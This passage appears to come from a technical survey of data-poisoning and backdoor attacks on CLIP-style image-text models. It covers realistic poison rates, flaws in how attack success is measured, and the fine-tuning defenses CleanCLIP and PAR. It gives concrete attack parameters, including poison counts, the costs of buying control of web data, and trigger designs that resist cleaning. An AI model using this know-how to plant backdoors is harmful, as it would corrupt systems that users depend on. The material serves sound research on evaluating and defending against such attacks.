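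Hashes also can't help if the poisoned image was already online when the dataset's creators computed them. They protect against someone who buys an expired domain later, but not against someone who publishes new pages and waits for a crawler to collect them. A dataset that includes the images themselves, such as YFCC100M (the source of YFCC-15M), has the same limitation.

The program committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They added that the publishers of LAION-400M had made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

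### The rates in experiments

Most pretraining experiments use poison rates between 0.0025% and 0.1%. Huang and colleagues used 0.01% for the patch and for targeted poisoning, but went up to 0.1% with most other triggers so that the attacks would succeed often enough to be worth detecting. They also tested their detection method at rates as high as 10%, which they call unrealistic. Experiments that poison an already trained model use higher rates than most pretraining experiments. Bansal and colleagues used 0.3%, and *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024), a paper on removing backdoors, used 0.5%.

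| Poison rate | Pairs in 3 million | Pairs in 400 million | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025% | 7 or 8 | 1,000 | Carlini and colleagues, for each target in LAION-400M |
| 0.0025% | 75 | 10,000 | Bansal and colleagues, lowest rate in pretraining |
| 0.01% | 300 | 40,000 | Carlini and Terzis, patch |
| 0.05% | 1,500 | 200,000 | Bansal and colleagues, usual rate in pretraining |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 400,000 | Huang and colleagues, most triggers other than the patch |
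| 0.3% | 9,000 | 1.2 million | Bansal and colleagues, fine-tuning |
| 0.5% | 15,000 | 2 million | Singh and colleagues, fine-tuning |

(The middle columns only convert the rates. The fine-tuning sets had about 500,000 and 400,000 pairs, so the actual poison counts were 1,500 and 2,000.)

The pretraining rates are realistic if judged only by control over images. A budget of $10,000 could buy control of even 0.1% of the images in CC3M. The two fine-tuning rates are above 0.15%, the most that $10,000 could buy in any of the image-caption datasets.

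The table also shows that the number of pairs an attacker needs depends heavily on whether results carry over to larger datasets by rate or by count. If an attack succeeds with 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, the same attack on 400 million pairs would need 40,000 (0.01%) if the rate has to stay the same, but only 300 (0.000075%) if the count does. The poison rates in Carlini and colleagues' targeted attacks fall between these two rates, but experiments that vary the dataset size are needed to determine whether rate or count governs success.

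### Poisoning a finished model

In the best-known fine-tuning experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained OpenAI's released ResNet-50 model for five more epochs on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, including 1,500 with a patch on the image and a banana caption. Afterwards the model classified 94.6% of patched ImageNet images as bananas, up from 0%. Clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, though the text of the paper describes this as no loss. They then used the poisoned model to test their method for removing backdoors.

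The 0.3% poison rate applies only to the last, short stage of training, so this result does not show that poisoning 0.3% of the data is enough to backdoor a model trained on 400 million pairs. The model processed 2.5 million examples during that stage, fewer than 1% of the number in a single pass through OpenAI's data, and no clean training followed that might have weakened the effect.

Spreading the same 1,500 pairs across all the pretraining data would give a poison rate of 0.000375%. At OpenAI's batch size of 32,768, about one batch in eight would contain a poisoned pair, while a batch of that size from the fine-tuning set would contain 98. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen in pretraining at 0.000375% either, because the model never had to learn the patch from such rare examples.

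The learning rate, by contrast, should have made the backdoor harder to plant. It started at 0.000001, 500 times lower than in the same researchers' pretraining runs, so each step changed the weights much less. Five epochs were still enough, possibly because the embeddings had already formed. A finished CLIP model maps descriptions of bananas to a stable region of the embedding space, and its image encoder can already tell many visual patterns apart, so training only has to map images with the patch to that region. During pretraining, the model has to learn the patch while the embeddings of the banana captions are still changing.

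Bansal and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, the same number and rate as before. The attack success rate was 99.7%. Both this figure and the earlier 94.6% are close to the maximum, so their similarity is weak evidence that the two kinds of training are equivalent. If the model trained from scratch had the usual 64 epochs, it was also trained on each poisoned pair 64 times instead of five.

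The fine-tuning experiment is a good simulation of the threat from a tampered checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that an attacker has poisoned and put back online. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same threat, with the attacker as the owner or provider of the model. The question of a realistic poison rate hardly arises here, because the attacker assembles the whole fine-tuning set and can choose 0.3% or 30%, as long as the model remains accurate enough to avoid suspicion.

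The rate does matter if a company fine-tunes a clean model on web data that someone else has poisoned. If the company used 500,000 random pairs from CC3M, an attacker with $10,000 and control of 0.11% of the images would control about 550 of them. That is roughly a third of the 1,500 used in the experiment, and only a few of the 550 would have captions that name the right class.

Researchers have practical reasons to start from a pretrained model even when they study web-scale poisoning. Huang and colleagues needed about 1,800 GPU-hours to test nine attacks on two types of encoder when pretraining on CC3M. The fine-tuning run processed less than a seventieth as many examples as Bansal and colleagues' own pretraining runs. The resulting model is also accurate enough that people might use it, unlike one trained on CC3M alone. A defense that lowers accuracy by five points is easier to judge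 on the more accurate model.

Singh and colleagues cite the work on expired domains as evidence that poisoning web data is practical, and they assume an attacker who can contaminate the data but has no influence on training. In their experiments, however, they poison finished CLIP models, which they say is to save computing time. Liang and colleagues do the same for efficiency and argue that their attack would work just as well through a poisoned dataset, because it leaves the normal training procedure unchanged. But they design their trigger with access to the weights of the model they attack, and someone who poisons a future pretraining run can't do that because the model doesn't exist yet. That attacker would have to design the trigger on another model and hope that it also works on the new one.

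The substitute is easier to justify for comparing triggers or defenses on the same poisoned model than for estimating how many pairs an attacker needs. Even those comparisons may not hold for pretraining, since a backdoor from five epochs of fine-tuning could be easier or harder to remove than one learned from the start. A high poison rate in fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee success. Singh and colleagues reached a 92% success rate with a striped patch on a ResNet-50 at a poison rate of only 0.05%. At 0.5%, a faint overlay of random noise worked on 99.4% of images with the same encoder but on only 50.9% with a vision transformer.

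## How should zero-shot attack success be measured?

A success rate such as 99.4% or 50.9% depends on the test as well as on the backdoor. Two evaluators with the same poisoned model and trigger can get different figures if one includes photographs that really show the target class, such as bananas, or chooses among ten classes instead of 1,000. The number of trained models also matters, because a rate from 50,000 test images and one model can be very precise for that model but a poor estimate of how well the attack works in general.

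### The definition

Let $u(x)$ be the embedding of image x, and let $w_k$ be the embedding of the victim's description of class k, averaged if the victim uses several templates. For a list K of candidate classes, the zero-shot classifier chooses

$$h(x) = \arg\max_{k \in K} \cos(u(x), w_k)$$

The attack success rate for a target class y′ and a set T of test images is then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x \oplus \text{trigger}) = y'\right]$$

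where the bracket counts 1 if the classifier chooses the target class and 0 otherwise. Targeted poisoning has no trigger, and each attack has only one test image, so the average runs over attacks instead of images. The formula leaves the evaluator to choose T, K, the descriptions, the target class and the position of the trigger.

### Bananas that really are bananas

When the attacker's target class is banana, a photograph of a banana with the trigger patch should be classified as a banana even if the backdoor fails, so a correct classification is not evidence that the attack worked. Bansal and colleagues define attack success rate in two ways. Their background section includes all test images with the trigger, while their evaluation section includes only those from classes other than the target. Yang and colleagues (2024) include test images with the trigger and don't mention excluding any.

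Counting images that already belong to the target class has little effect on ImageNet. The validation set has 50 images per class among 50,000, so including the target class, banana, changes the success rate by at most 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, each class makes up 10% of the test images. If a model is 90% accurate and the trigger has no effect, counting every image still gives a success rate of at least 9%.

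Even without the real bananas, a clean model sometimes answers "banana", and the trigger itself may make that more likely. The remedy is to put the same trigger on the same images, run them through a clean model, and subtract:

$$\text{excess ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}$$

The correction is negligible for a patch of random pixels. Bansal and colleagues report a 0% attack success rate for OpenAI's released model before they poisoned it.

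A clean model's attack success rate could be high when the attacker has optimized the trigger. In *BadCLIP++*, a 2026 successor to their earlier attack, Liang and colleagues freeze a clean CLIP model and adjust a patch until the model places images with the patch close to descriptions of the target class, banana. The clean model may therefore already classify many of these images as bananas. They then poison the same model and report a success rate of 99.99%, but their table has only a dash for the clean model's rate, so readers can't tell how much of the 99.99% comes from poisoning.

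### The list of classes

Suppose an attack's target class is banana, and an image with the trigger has a cosine similarity of 0.31 to the description of a lemon, 0.29 to that of a banana, and less to everything else. The attack fails with ImageNet's classes, which include lemons, but would succeed with a list that left lemons out. Removing any class except the target can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse, so shortening the list this way gives an equal or higher success rate on the same images. The rate for random guessing also rises, from 0.1% with 1,000 classes to 10% with ten.

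Chen and colleagues report clean accuracy and success rate together, on test datasets ranging from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to ImageNet. Success rates measured with such different class lists are not comparable, even for the same model. Some lists don't contain the target class. For instance, the 196 classes in Stanford Cars are all types of car, so the success rate of a banana backdoor is always zero.

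Liang and colleagues use substitute measures when the target class is missing. One counts predictions of a semantically related class. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, every attack they test scores between 55% and 73% by this measure. One attack with a zero-shot success rate of only 2.86% on ImageNet scores 68% on the breeds, probably because the target there was "dog" and any dog breed counted. Twenty-five of the 37 breeds are dogs, so a clean model that never confused a cat with a dog would also score about 68%. The table gives no score for the clean model.

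They also measure the share of triggered images that receive the most frequent prediction. They use this measure for photographs of house numbers, which the model classifies as one of ten digits. The most frequent digit must therefore account for at least 10% of the images, but one attack in the table is listed at 5.92%. The calculation must have differed from the definition, perhaps by counting only wrong answers.

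### Prompts, targets and placement

When the poisoned captions resemble the class descriptions in the test, as they do in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the success rate may not carry over to a victim who phrases the classes differently. Testing the same model with templates the attacker did not use would show, without further training, how much the backdoor depends on the wording.

Most of the studies with a fixed target use "banana", while *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses "umbrella". A fixed class makes it easier to compare triggers or defenses, because the class can't explain the differences between them, but the results may not apply to other classes. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) gives some evidence that results vary by class. It fine-tuned CLIP so that captions about one class would retrieve images of another,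 and tried all combinations of 20 classes. Most worked well, but "person" was a harder target. The paper's explanation is that many photographs with other labels, such as chairs and monitors, also show people, so the clean data contain more correct pairs about people than the labels suggest.

Choosing target classes at random helps only if the evaluator chooses many of them. Yang and colleagues (2024) draw one random class for each attack, so a difference in success rate between their patch and label-consistent attacks could come from the trigger or the class. Carlini and Terzis draw random classes across 32 models, which averages out much of the variation between classes.

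The position of the patch in the test images matters because a model that has learned a patch in one corner recognizes it less well elsewhere. Yang and colleagues (2023) put the patch in the upper left corner in both training and testing, so their success rate applies to an attacker who controls the exact pixels the model receives. If a website crops the picture first, the patch may move or disappear. Bansal and colleagues place the patch at random, which is a harder test.

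Attack success also depends on the kind of image the trigger is applied to. Liang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on ImageNet photographs and on sketches of the same classes. The patch worked on about 97% of both, but the success rate fell from 99.6% on photographs to 88.9% on sketches for a blended overlay, and from 98.4% to 86.5% for warping.

### How many models?

A backdoor may succeed in one training run and fail in the next because the initial weights, the order of the data and, in some studies, the target are chosen at random. Carlini and Terzis saw this in a small model with 5 million parameters, where their measure of how strongly the patch affects the embeddings was 5.4 in one run and 0.3 in another. An evaluator therefore needs several independently trained models to estimate how often an attack works.

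Carlini and Terzis measure attack success by counting models. For targeted poisoning they needed only 32 models in total, because one model can contain attacks on several images. For backdoors they needed 32 models for each poison rate, because they could plant only one backdoor per model. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead count the 16 images they attacked in a single model.

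Sixteen is a small number even if all the outcomes are independent. Suppose that none of the 16 attacks succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{16}$, which falls to 5% when p is about 17%. A reported rate of 0% is thus compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The same kind of exact binomial calculation gives these ranges:

| Successes | Reported rate | Compatible true rates (95%) |
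|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0% | up to 17% (one-sided) |
| 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 2% to 38% |
| 15 of 16 | 93.75% | 70% to 99.8% |
| 0 of 32 | 0% | up to 9% (one-sided) |
| 16 of 32 | 50% | 32% to 68% |

Sixteen attacks are enough to show that a defense works when the number that succeed falls from 15 to 2, at least for that pair of models, but they are too few to rank good defenses. Yang and colleagues (2023) report a success rate of 12.5% for one setting of their defense, RoCLIP, and 0% for a stronger setting, a difference of two images. If two equally good defenses each faced 16 attacks and two attacks succeeded in total, both would be against the same defense 48% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 independent attacks with no successes.

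The ranges in the table are also too narrow for 16 targets in one model, because the targets share the same initial weights, clean data and training run. If one of them fails because the model learned rare pairs poorly, others will probably fail too. Let ρ be the correlation between two outcomes in the same model. The n targets are then worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a modest ρ of 0.2, 16 targets count as four, and zero successes in four trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 53%. Estimating ρ takes several training runs, and Yang and colleagues used one per result. They expect their design to produce success rates at least as high as Carlini and Terzis's, but they don't test the two designs against each other.

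The same problem is easier to overlook for backdoors because the number of test images is so large. Bansal and colleagues measured their 95.26% on nearly 50,000 images, which gives a margin of error of only 0.2 points. Yang and colleagues (2023) used 300 images. In both cases the margin of error applies to one backdoor in one model, and testing more images can't reveal how often training would produce that backdoor again.

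An average over models can also hide how much they vary. Carlini and Terzis's 50% could mean that half of the models had a nearly perfect backdoor and the other half had none, or that every model responded to the patch about half the time. These cases would be very different for an attacker who can poison only one training run, and a list of the 32 individual results would distinguish them.

Counts are also easier to check than percentages. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the success rate of targeted poisoning against a filtering method as 53.84% in the text and 58.3% in the table. Neither rate is possible with 16 targets, though 7 of 13 would fit the first and 7 of 12 the second. *ToxicTextCLIP* uses 24 target images but reports one success rate of 64.17%, which would require between 15 and 16 successes. That figure may be a misprint or an average over several runs.

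### The backdoor z-score

For a trigger t and random pairs of test images x and y, the z-score that Carlini and Terzis used in their patch tests is

$$z = \frac{\text{mean}\,\cos(u(x \oplus t), u(y \oplus t)) - \text{mean}\,\cos(u(x), u(y))}{\text{standard deviation of}\,\cos(u(x), u(y))}$$

The formula in their paper divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, but this must be a slip. They describe an average similarity of 0.78 between triggered images as five standard deviations above the 0.1 for ordinary images, which implies a standard deviation of (0.78 − 0.1)/5, or about 0.14. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, far above their highest reported scores of about 6.

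The score saves compute because it varies less from model to model than the success rate does, so eight models per setting were enough. Comparing five poison rates and two ways of placing the patch took 80 models, or about 8,000 GPU-hours. With 32 models per setting, it would have taken 32,000.

They justify the score with a measurement on ordinary ImageNet images, where the probability that two images belong to the same class rises roughly exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. They conclude that the score "directly measures attack success rate but with a much lower variance". This overstates what the score measures, because two images can receive the same class without receiving the attacker's. The formula does not include the target class, the class descriptions or the text encoder. A model could embed all triggered images in one tight cluster, classify them all as lemons,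 and get a high score even though the banana attack had failed.

The score may have low variance partly because it ignores the description. If the model learns the patch in nearly every run, and success then depends on whether the cluster of patched images happens to lie closest to the right description, the score is stable because it leaves out the uncertain step.

The baseline is also incomplete because the score compares triggered and ordinary images only in the poisoned model. Adding the same patch to two photographs makes them slightly more alike even for a clean model, which matters most for large patches and overlays. Computing the score for a clean model with the same trigger would correct for this effect.

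The z-score remains useful for testing whether the image encoder has learned a trigger and how that depends on patch or dataset size, but the success rate is needed to measure how often an attacker gets the intended class.

### When a linear probe disagrees

Carlini and Terzis found that a targeted poisoning attack worked on a linear probe if and only if it worked in zero-shot classification. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier was sometimes vulnerable when the probe was not, even though both use the same image embeddings. Carlini and Terzis left the reason for this difference to future work.

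Later results differ widely:

| Study | How the model was poisoned | Trigger | Zero-shot ASR | Linear-probe ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Pretraining on CC3M | Patch | 99.94% | 89.81% |
| Liang and colleagues | Fine-tuning OpenAI's model | Patch | 97.00% | 0.19% |
| Liang and colleagues | Fine-tuning OpenAI's model | Optimized patch (*BadCLIP++*) | 99.99% | 87.43% |

All the rates are for ImageNet. With an ordinary patch, the fine-tuned model classified almost every triggered image as a banana when text defined the classes, but almost none when photographs did.

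A measurement by Bansal and colleagues suggests how this can happen. In their poisoned model, the average cosine similarity between triggered images and real photographs of bananas was only about 0.25. The triggered images had moved close to the description of a banana but not to photographs of bananas. The zero-shot classifier predicts "banana" because it compares images with descriptions. A probe learns what bananas look like from clean photographs, none of which lie near the triggered images, so its training hardly constrains which class it assigns to them. The probe on their model still usually predicted "banana", but that result isn't guaranteed.

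The brief fine-tuning in Liang and colleagues' experiment may have made the disagreement larger. A zero-shot prediction changes when a different description becomes the closest to the image embedding, which might take only a small movement of that embedding. Pretraining from scratch can change the embeddings much more. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also differ in other ways.

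Liang and colleagues also pull the triggered images toward the average embedding of real banana photographs, which is probably why the optimized patch works on the probe. They do this on the clean model, so the missing baseline is a problem here too.

A zero-shot success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses CLIP only to supply features for another classifier. Likewise, a low attack success rate on a probe is weak evidence that the model is safe for zero-shot use.

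### Search instead of classification

Many people use CLIP for image search, in which the model ranks a whole collection by similarity to the query instead of choosing from a list of classes. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* measures attacks on search with Hit@k, the share of queries for which at least one target image appears among the first k results. It also reports MinRank, the average position of the first target image, which is lower when the attack is more successful.

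Hit@k rises with k even if there is no attack. If 25 of 1,000 images show the target class, a random ordering puts at least one of them first 2.5% of the time and in the first ten about 22% of the time. A clean baseline is therefore essential, and *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* supplies one. In one experiment the attacker wanted captions about boats to retrieve dogs from the COCO dataset:

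| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Hit@5 | 6.0% | 27.2% |
| Hit@10 | 12.0% | 60.4% |
| MinRank | 125 | 14 |

The attack had no effect on Hit@1, but it was five times as likely as chance confusion to return a dog in the top ten results (Hit@10). The appropriate measure depends on whether users look at one result or a page of them.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about which encoder is easier to poison. When the experimenters trained only one of the two encoders on the poisoned COCO data, Hit@1 was higher for the text encoder (3.2% against 0.8%), but MinRank was better for the image encoder (18 against 23).

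*ToxicTextCLIP* also reports a baseline without an attack, with Hit@1 at 0.38%, Hit@5 at 2.64% and Hit@10 at 5.84%. It gives the same three values for models trained on CC3M and on YFCC-15M, though different models are unlikely to agree so closely. The paper defines Hit@k as the proportion of target images that rank in the top k. With 25 images per class, Hit@1 couldn't exceed 4% under that definition, but the paper reports values above 90%, so the calculation presumably also counts queries.

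### Success rates need an accuracy beside them

A low attack success rate is good only if the model is still useful. A model that has learned nothing is immune to backdoors and predicts the attacker's class about 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, the same as any other class. Nearly all papers therefore report clean accuracy alongside the success rate. For example, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured success rates of 0% for most attacks against RoCLIP on CC3M, but its ImageNet accuracy was 5.8%, compared with 19.4% for an undefended model.

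A defended model must be compared with an undefended model trained on the same data, since models trained on CC3M alone reach only 17% to 19% accuracy, while OpenAI's model reaches about 58% after poisoned fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues report that SafeCLIP, a defense that Yang and colleagues (2024) designed for training from scratch, reduces attack success rates to below 0.4% but leaves an accuracy of only 15% to 21%, which they call almost unusable. Most of the gap from 58% may be due to the small training dataset. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on CC3M, SafeCLIP reached 18.2%, about one point less than the undefended model.

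Clean accuracy also affects what a successful attack means. At 19% accuracy, the model misclassifies 81% of ImageNet photographs without a trigger, so even a perfect backdoor can spoil a correct answer for at most 19% of the images. For the rest, it replaces one mistake with another. In a model with 58% accuracy, the same success rate would spoil about three times as many correct answers. An evaluator can measure how often the trigger spoils a correct answer by computing the success rate only on images that the model classifies correctly without it.

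Small differences in accuracy between single models mean little. Bansal and colleagues pretrained four models that differed only in the trigger and the 1,500 pairs that carried it, and the models' accuracies ranged from 18.33% to 19.33%. If accuracy rises or falls by half a point when a defense is applied, the defense may not be the cause.

Comparing results also requires the same test set. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports a clean accuracy of 33.43% for a model trained on one million CC3M pairs, but measures it on the CC3M validation set. That figure is not comparable with the 19% that others get on ImageNet after training on three million pairs.

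### What a paper should report

- **The number of independently trained models, with the result for each.** If several targets share a model, the paper should say so and give successes as counts, such as 2 of 16.
- **The success rate on images from other classes, beside the rate for a clean model with the same trigger.** For an optimized trigger, the clean model's rate is indispensable.
- **The class list and the prompts**, including whether the poisoned captions use the same templates. One test with different templates would be enough to reveal a strong dependence on wording.
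- **The target classes and how the researchers chose them.** Several classes are better than one, and comparisons between triggers should use the same ones.
- **The position of the trigger in training and in testing.**
- **Clean accuracy on a named test set**, with that of an undefended model trained on the same data for the same time.
- **A result for each intended use.** A claim about image features needs a linear probe, and a claim about search needs Hit@k at more than one k, both with clean baselines.

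Once a clean model and the poisoned models are trained, most of this requires only more test runs, which take minutes or hours. Training more models takes much more compute. A laboratory that can train only a few would learn more about an attack's reliability from three models with different random seeds and target classes than from another 50,000 test images.

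## Can fine-tuning remove a backdoor from a poisoned model?

Fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors almost completely and leaves others largely in place. Bansal and colleagues introduced CleanCLIP, the best-known method of this kind, and used it to reduce the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a patch of random pixels from 99.94% to 10.46%. Singh and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on another model, with a patch of coloured stripes as the trigger, and the backdoor still succeeded 62.3% of the time.

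Fine-tuning suits someone who has downloaded a finished model and has no access to its training data. It also takes little computation. The fine-tuning in the main CleanCLIP experiment processed a million pairs, about half a percent of the 192 million processed in each pretraining run.

### How CleanCLIP works

Bansal and colleagues reasoned that the link between the trigger and the name of the target class would weaken if the encoders also had to learn about images and texts separately. Their method changes the weights of a poisoned model. It does not filter pairs, and it never uses the poisoned dataset. It has four steps:

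1. Collect clean pairs. The default is 100,000 pairs from CC3M, or 3.3% of the dataset.
2. Make an altered copy of every image and every caption. AutoAugment alters the images with operations such as rotation, shearing and colour changes. EDA (Easy Data Augmentation) alters the captions by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting words.
3. Compute two losses for each batch: the usual contrastive loss between images and captions, and a unimodal contrastive loss that compares images with altered images and captions with altered captions.
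4. Update both encoders to reduce the sum of the two. The default is 10 epochs with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a fiftieth of the rate in pretraining.

Write $\tilde{u}_j$ and $\tilde{v}_j$ for the embeddings of the altered image and caption. The unimodal loss is

$$L_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_j,\tilde{u}_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(u_j,\tilde{u}_k)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\cos(v_j,\tilde{v}_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(v_j,\tilde{v}_k)/\tau}}\right]$$

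and the full loss is

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L + \lambda_2 L_{\text{uni}}$$

where L is the contrastive loss that CLIP already uses. Both weights are 1 by default. The unimodal loss is low when each image lies closer to its own altered copy than to the altered copies of other images, and likewise for captions.

Bansal and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together on four models that they had pretrained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs each:

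| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | Patch ASR | Noise overlay ASR | Warping ASR | Label-consistent ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% | 18.3–19.3% |
| Contrastive loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% | 17.8–18.5% |
| Unimodal loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% | 18.1–19.0% |

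The contrastive loss alone barely helped, probably because clean pairs never contain the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't raise the loss on them and training gets no signal to remove it. The unimodal loss alone removed the backdoors, but the models lost 30 to 40% of their accuracy. Without a loss that compares images with captions, the two encoders drift out of alignment, which weakens the link between the trigger and "banana" along with all the useful links between images and text.

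With both losses, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but only the warping backdoor's success rate dropped to the level of random guessing. At a success rate of 10%, the model would still classify about 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images as bananas, a hundred times as many as random guessing would produce.

CleanCLIP also changed the image embeddings. It raised the average cosine similarity between photographs with and without the noise overlay from 0.19 to 0.72, as calculated from distances in slides by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone raised it only to 0.21. CleanCLIP also reduced the patch's success rate on a linear probe from 89.81% to 3.73%, with no loss of accuracy.

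### How much clean data, and which kind?

Changing the default settings gave mixed results. Raising the weight of the unimodal loss, λ₂, from 0.5 to 8 steadily reduced the success rate of the noise overlay and hardly affected accuracy. For the patch, a weight of 8 left a success rate of 7.7% instead of 10.46%. At that weight, backdoors from fewer poisoned pairs were easier to remove, with success rates falling to 3.66% for 300 pairs and 2.38% for 75. All three backdoors had worked on at least 95% of images before cleaning.

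The amount of clean data mattered mostly for patches:

| Clean pairs | Patch | Noise overlay | Warping | Label-consistent (also a patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 5.9% | 0.16% | 27.52% |
| 50,000 | 50.32% | 1.74% | 0.02% | 20.28% |
| 100,000 | 10.46% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 11.08% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes a backdoor less easily when the trigger is a visible patch than when it is a faint change to the whole image. It is unclear from the table whether removing patch backdoors requires more varied data or just more training, because ten epochs on 100,000 pairs contain ten times as many steps as ten epochs on 10,000. Small differences are also unreliable, since the success rate for the overlay with 100,000 pairs is 7.2% here but 9.8% in the main table, although the settings should be the same.

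The clean pairs need not come from the pretraining dataset. Bansal and colleagues tried 100,000 pairs from each of two other captioned collections, COCO and SBU Captions. Averaged over the four triggers, the success rate fell to 9.76% with COCO and 6.92% with SBU. The averages hide large differences:

| Source of clean pairs | Patch | Noise overlay | Warping | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
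| COCO | 29.31% | 0% | 3.79% | 5.96% |
| SBU Captions | 2.5% | 19.74% | 5.4% | 0.04% |

Nothing about the two collections obviously explains why one worked better on the patch and the other on the overlay. Accuracy fell from about 19% to 15% with both. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between these collections and CC3M, but they had also raised the learning rate fiftyfold, which could have had the same effect.

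They then cleaned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning. With 250,000 clean pairs, the patch's success rate dropped from 94.6% to 17%, and accuracy dropped from 58.4% to 57%. The backdoor was removed less completely than on the CC3M models, despite two and a half times as much clean data. One possible reason is that the learning rate, which later experiments show matters a great deal, was a tenth of the default.

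### Fine-tuning with labels

Someone who needs a classifier for a fixed list of classes can instead fine-tune the image encoder on labelled images. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each class. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 0% for three of the triggers and 0.17% for the label-consistent attack, and accuracy rose to about 41%.

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor because it changed the encoder, not just because it used clean labels. A linear probe on the poisoned model was also trained on clean ImageNet labels and reached a similar accuracy of about 40%, but its encoder stayed frozen and the backdoor remained.

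Even 5,000 labelled images reduced the success rate to 0%, but accuracy was only 12.7%, lower than the poisoned model's zero-shot accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder loses much of what it learned in pretraining, including the backdoor. The fine-tuned model is also an ordinary classifier with fixed classes. Bansal and colleagues report no test of whether its image encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder, so the method is no substitute for CleanCLIP for zero-shot classification or search.

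### Triggers that the augmentations do not resemble

Singh and colleagues suspected that CleanCLIP works best on triggers that resemble its image augmentations. They designed four that don't:

- a 16 × 16 patch of stripes, each one pixel wide and in a random bright colour, black or white
- the same kind of stripes over the whole image, at a strength of 3%
- low-contrast triangles over the whole image, at a strength of 15%
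- the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red letters

They planted these and the standard triggers in OpenAI's models through fine-tuning, and then cleaned the models with 250,000 other pairs from CC3M. These are the ImageNet success rates before and after cleaning, including those for PAR, their own method, which the next part explains:

| Trigger | ResNet-50, before | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32, before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
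|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Random overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

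(ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer. Both methods cost four to five points of accuracy in most cases.)

CleanCLIP left each new trigger with a success rate above 40%, except for the striped overlay on the vision transformer. To test their explanation, Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations. The success rate of the striped overlay on the ResNet-50 then fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, while that of the text trigger only fell from 42.4% to 34.6%. CleanCLIP can therefore remove a structured trigger if the defender guesses what it looks like, but adding that pattern to the augmentations helps little with other triggers.

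Their account of the older triggers is less convincing. They suggest that CleanCLIP removes random noise because AutoAugment includes it, but AutoAugment's standard operations change geometry, colour, contrast and sharpness, and none adds noise. Warping fits the explanation better because it's a geometric change, and CleanCLIP removed it more completely than any other trigger in both papers.

Singh and colleagues also increased the weight of the unimodal loss to as much as 1,000. The success rate of the striped patch stayed about the same while accuracy fell. Bansal and colleagues had found that a higher weight helped, but they had varied it on a random overlay. The learning rate had a much larger effect on the striped patch:

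| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.00002 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.00003 | 49.8% | 16.8% |

From this they conclude that CleanCLIP cleans only by moving the weights away from the poisoned ones, and that the unimodal loss contributes nothing. The evidence supports this for the striped patch, but the general claim conflicts with their own experiment, because adding stripes to the augmentations changes only the unimodal loss. It also conflicts with the first CleanCLIP results, where adding the unimodal loss reduced the random patch's success rate from 99.8% to 10.46%.

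Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone at high learning rates would settle whether the unimodal loss helps remove backdoors. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) ran this test for the random patch in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*. At the learning rates they tried, the contrastive loss alone lowered the attack's success rate only when accuracy also dropped substantially, while the contrastive and unimodal losses together could remove the same backdoor without reducing accuracy. The unimodal loss therefore helps against some triggers.

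### Perturb and recover

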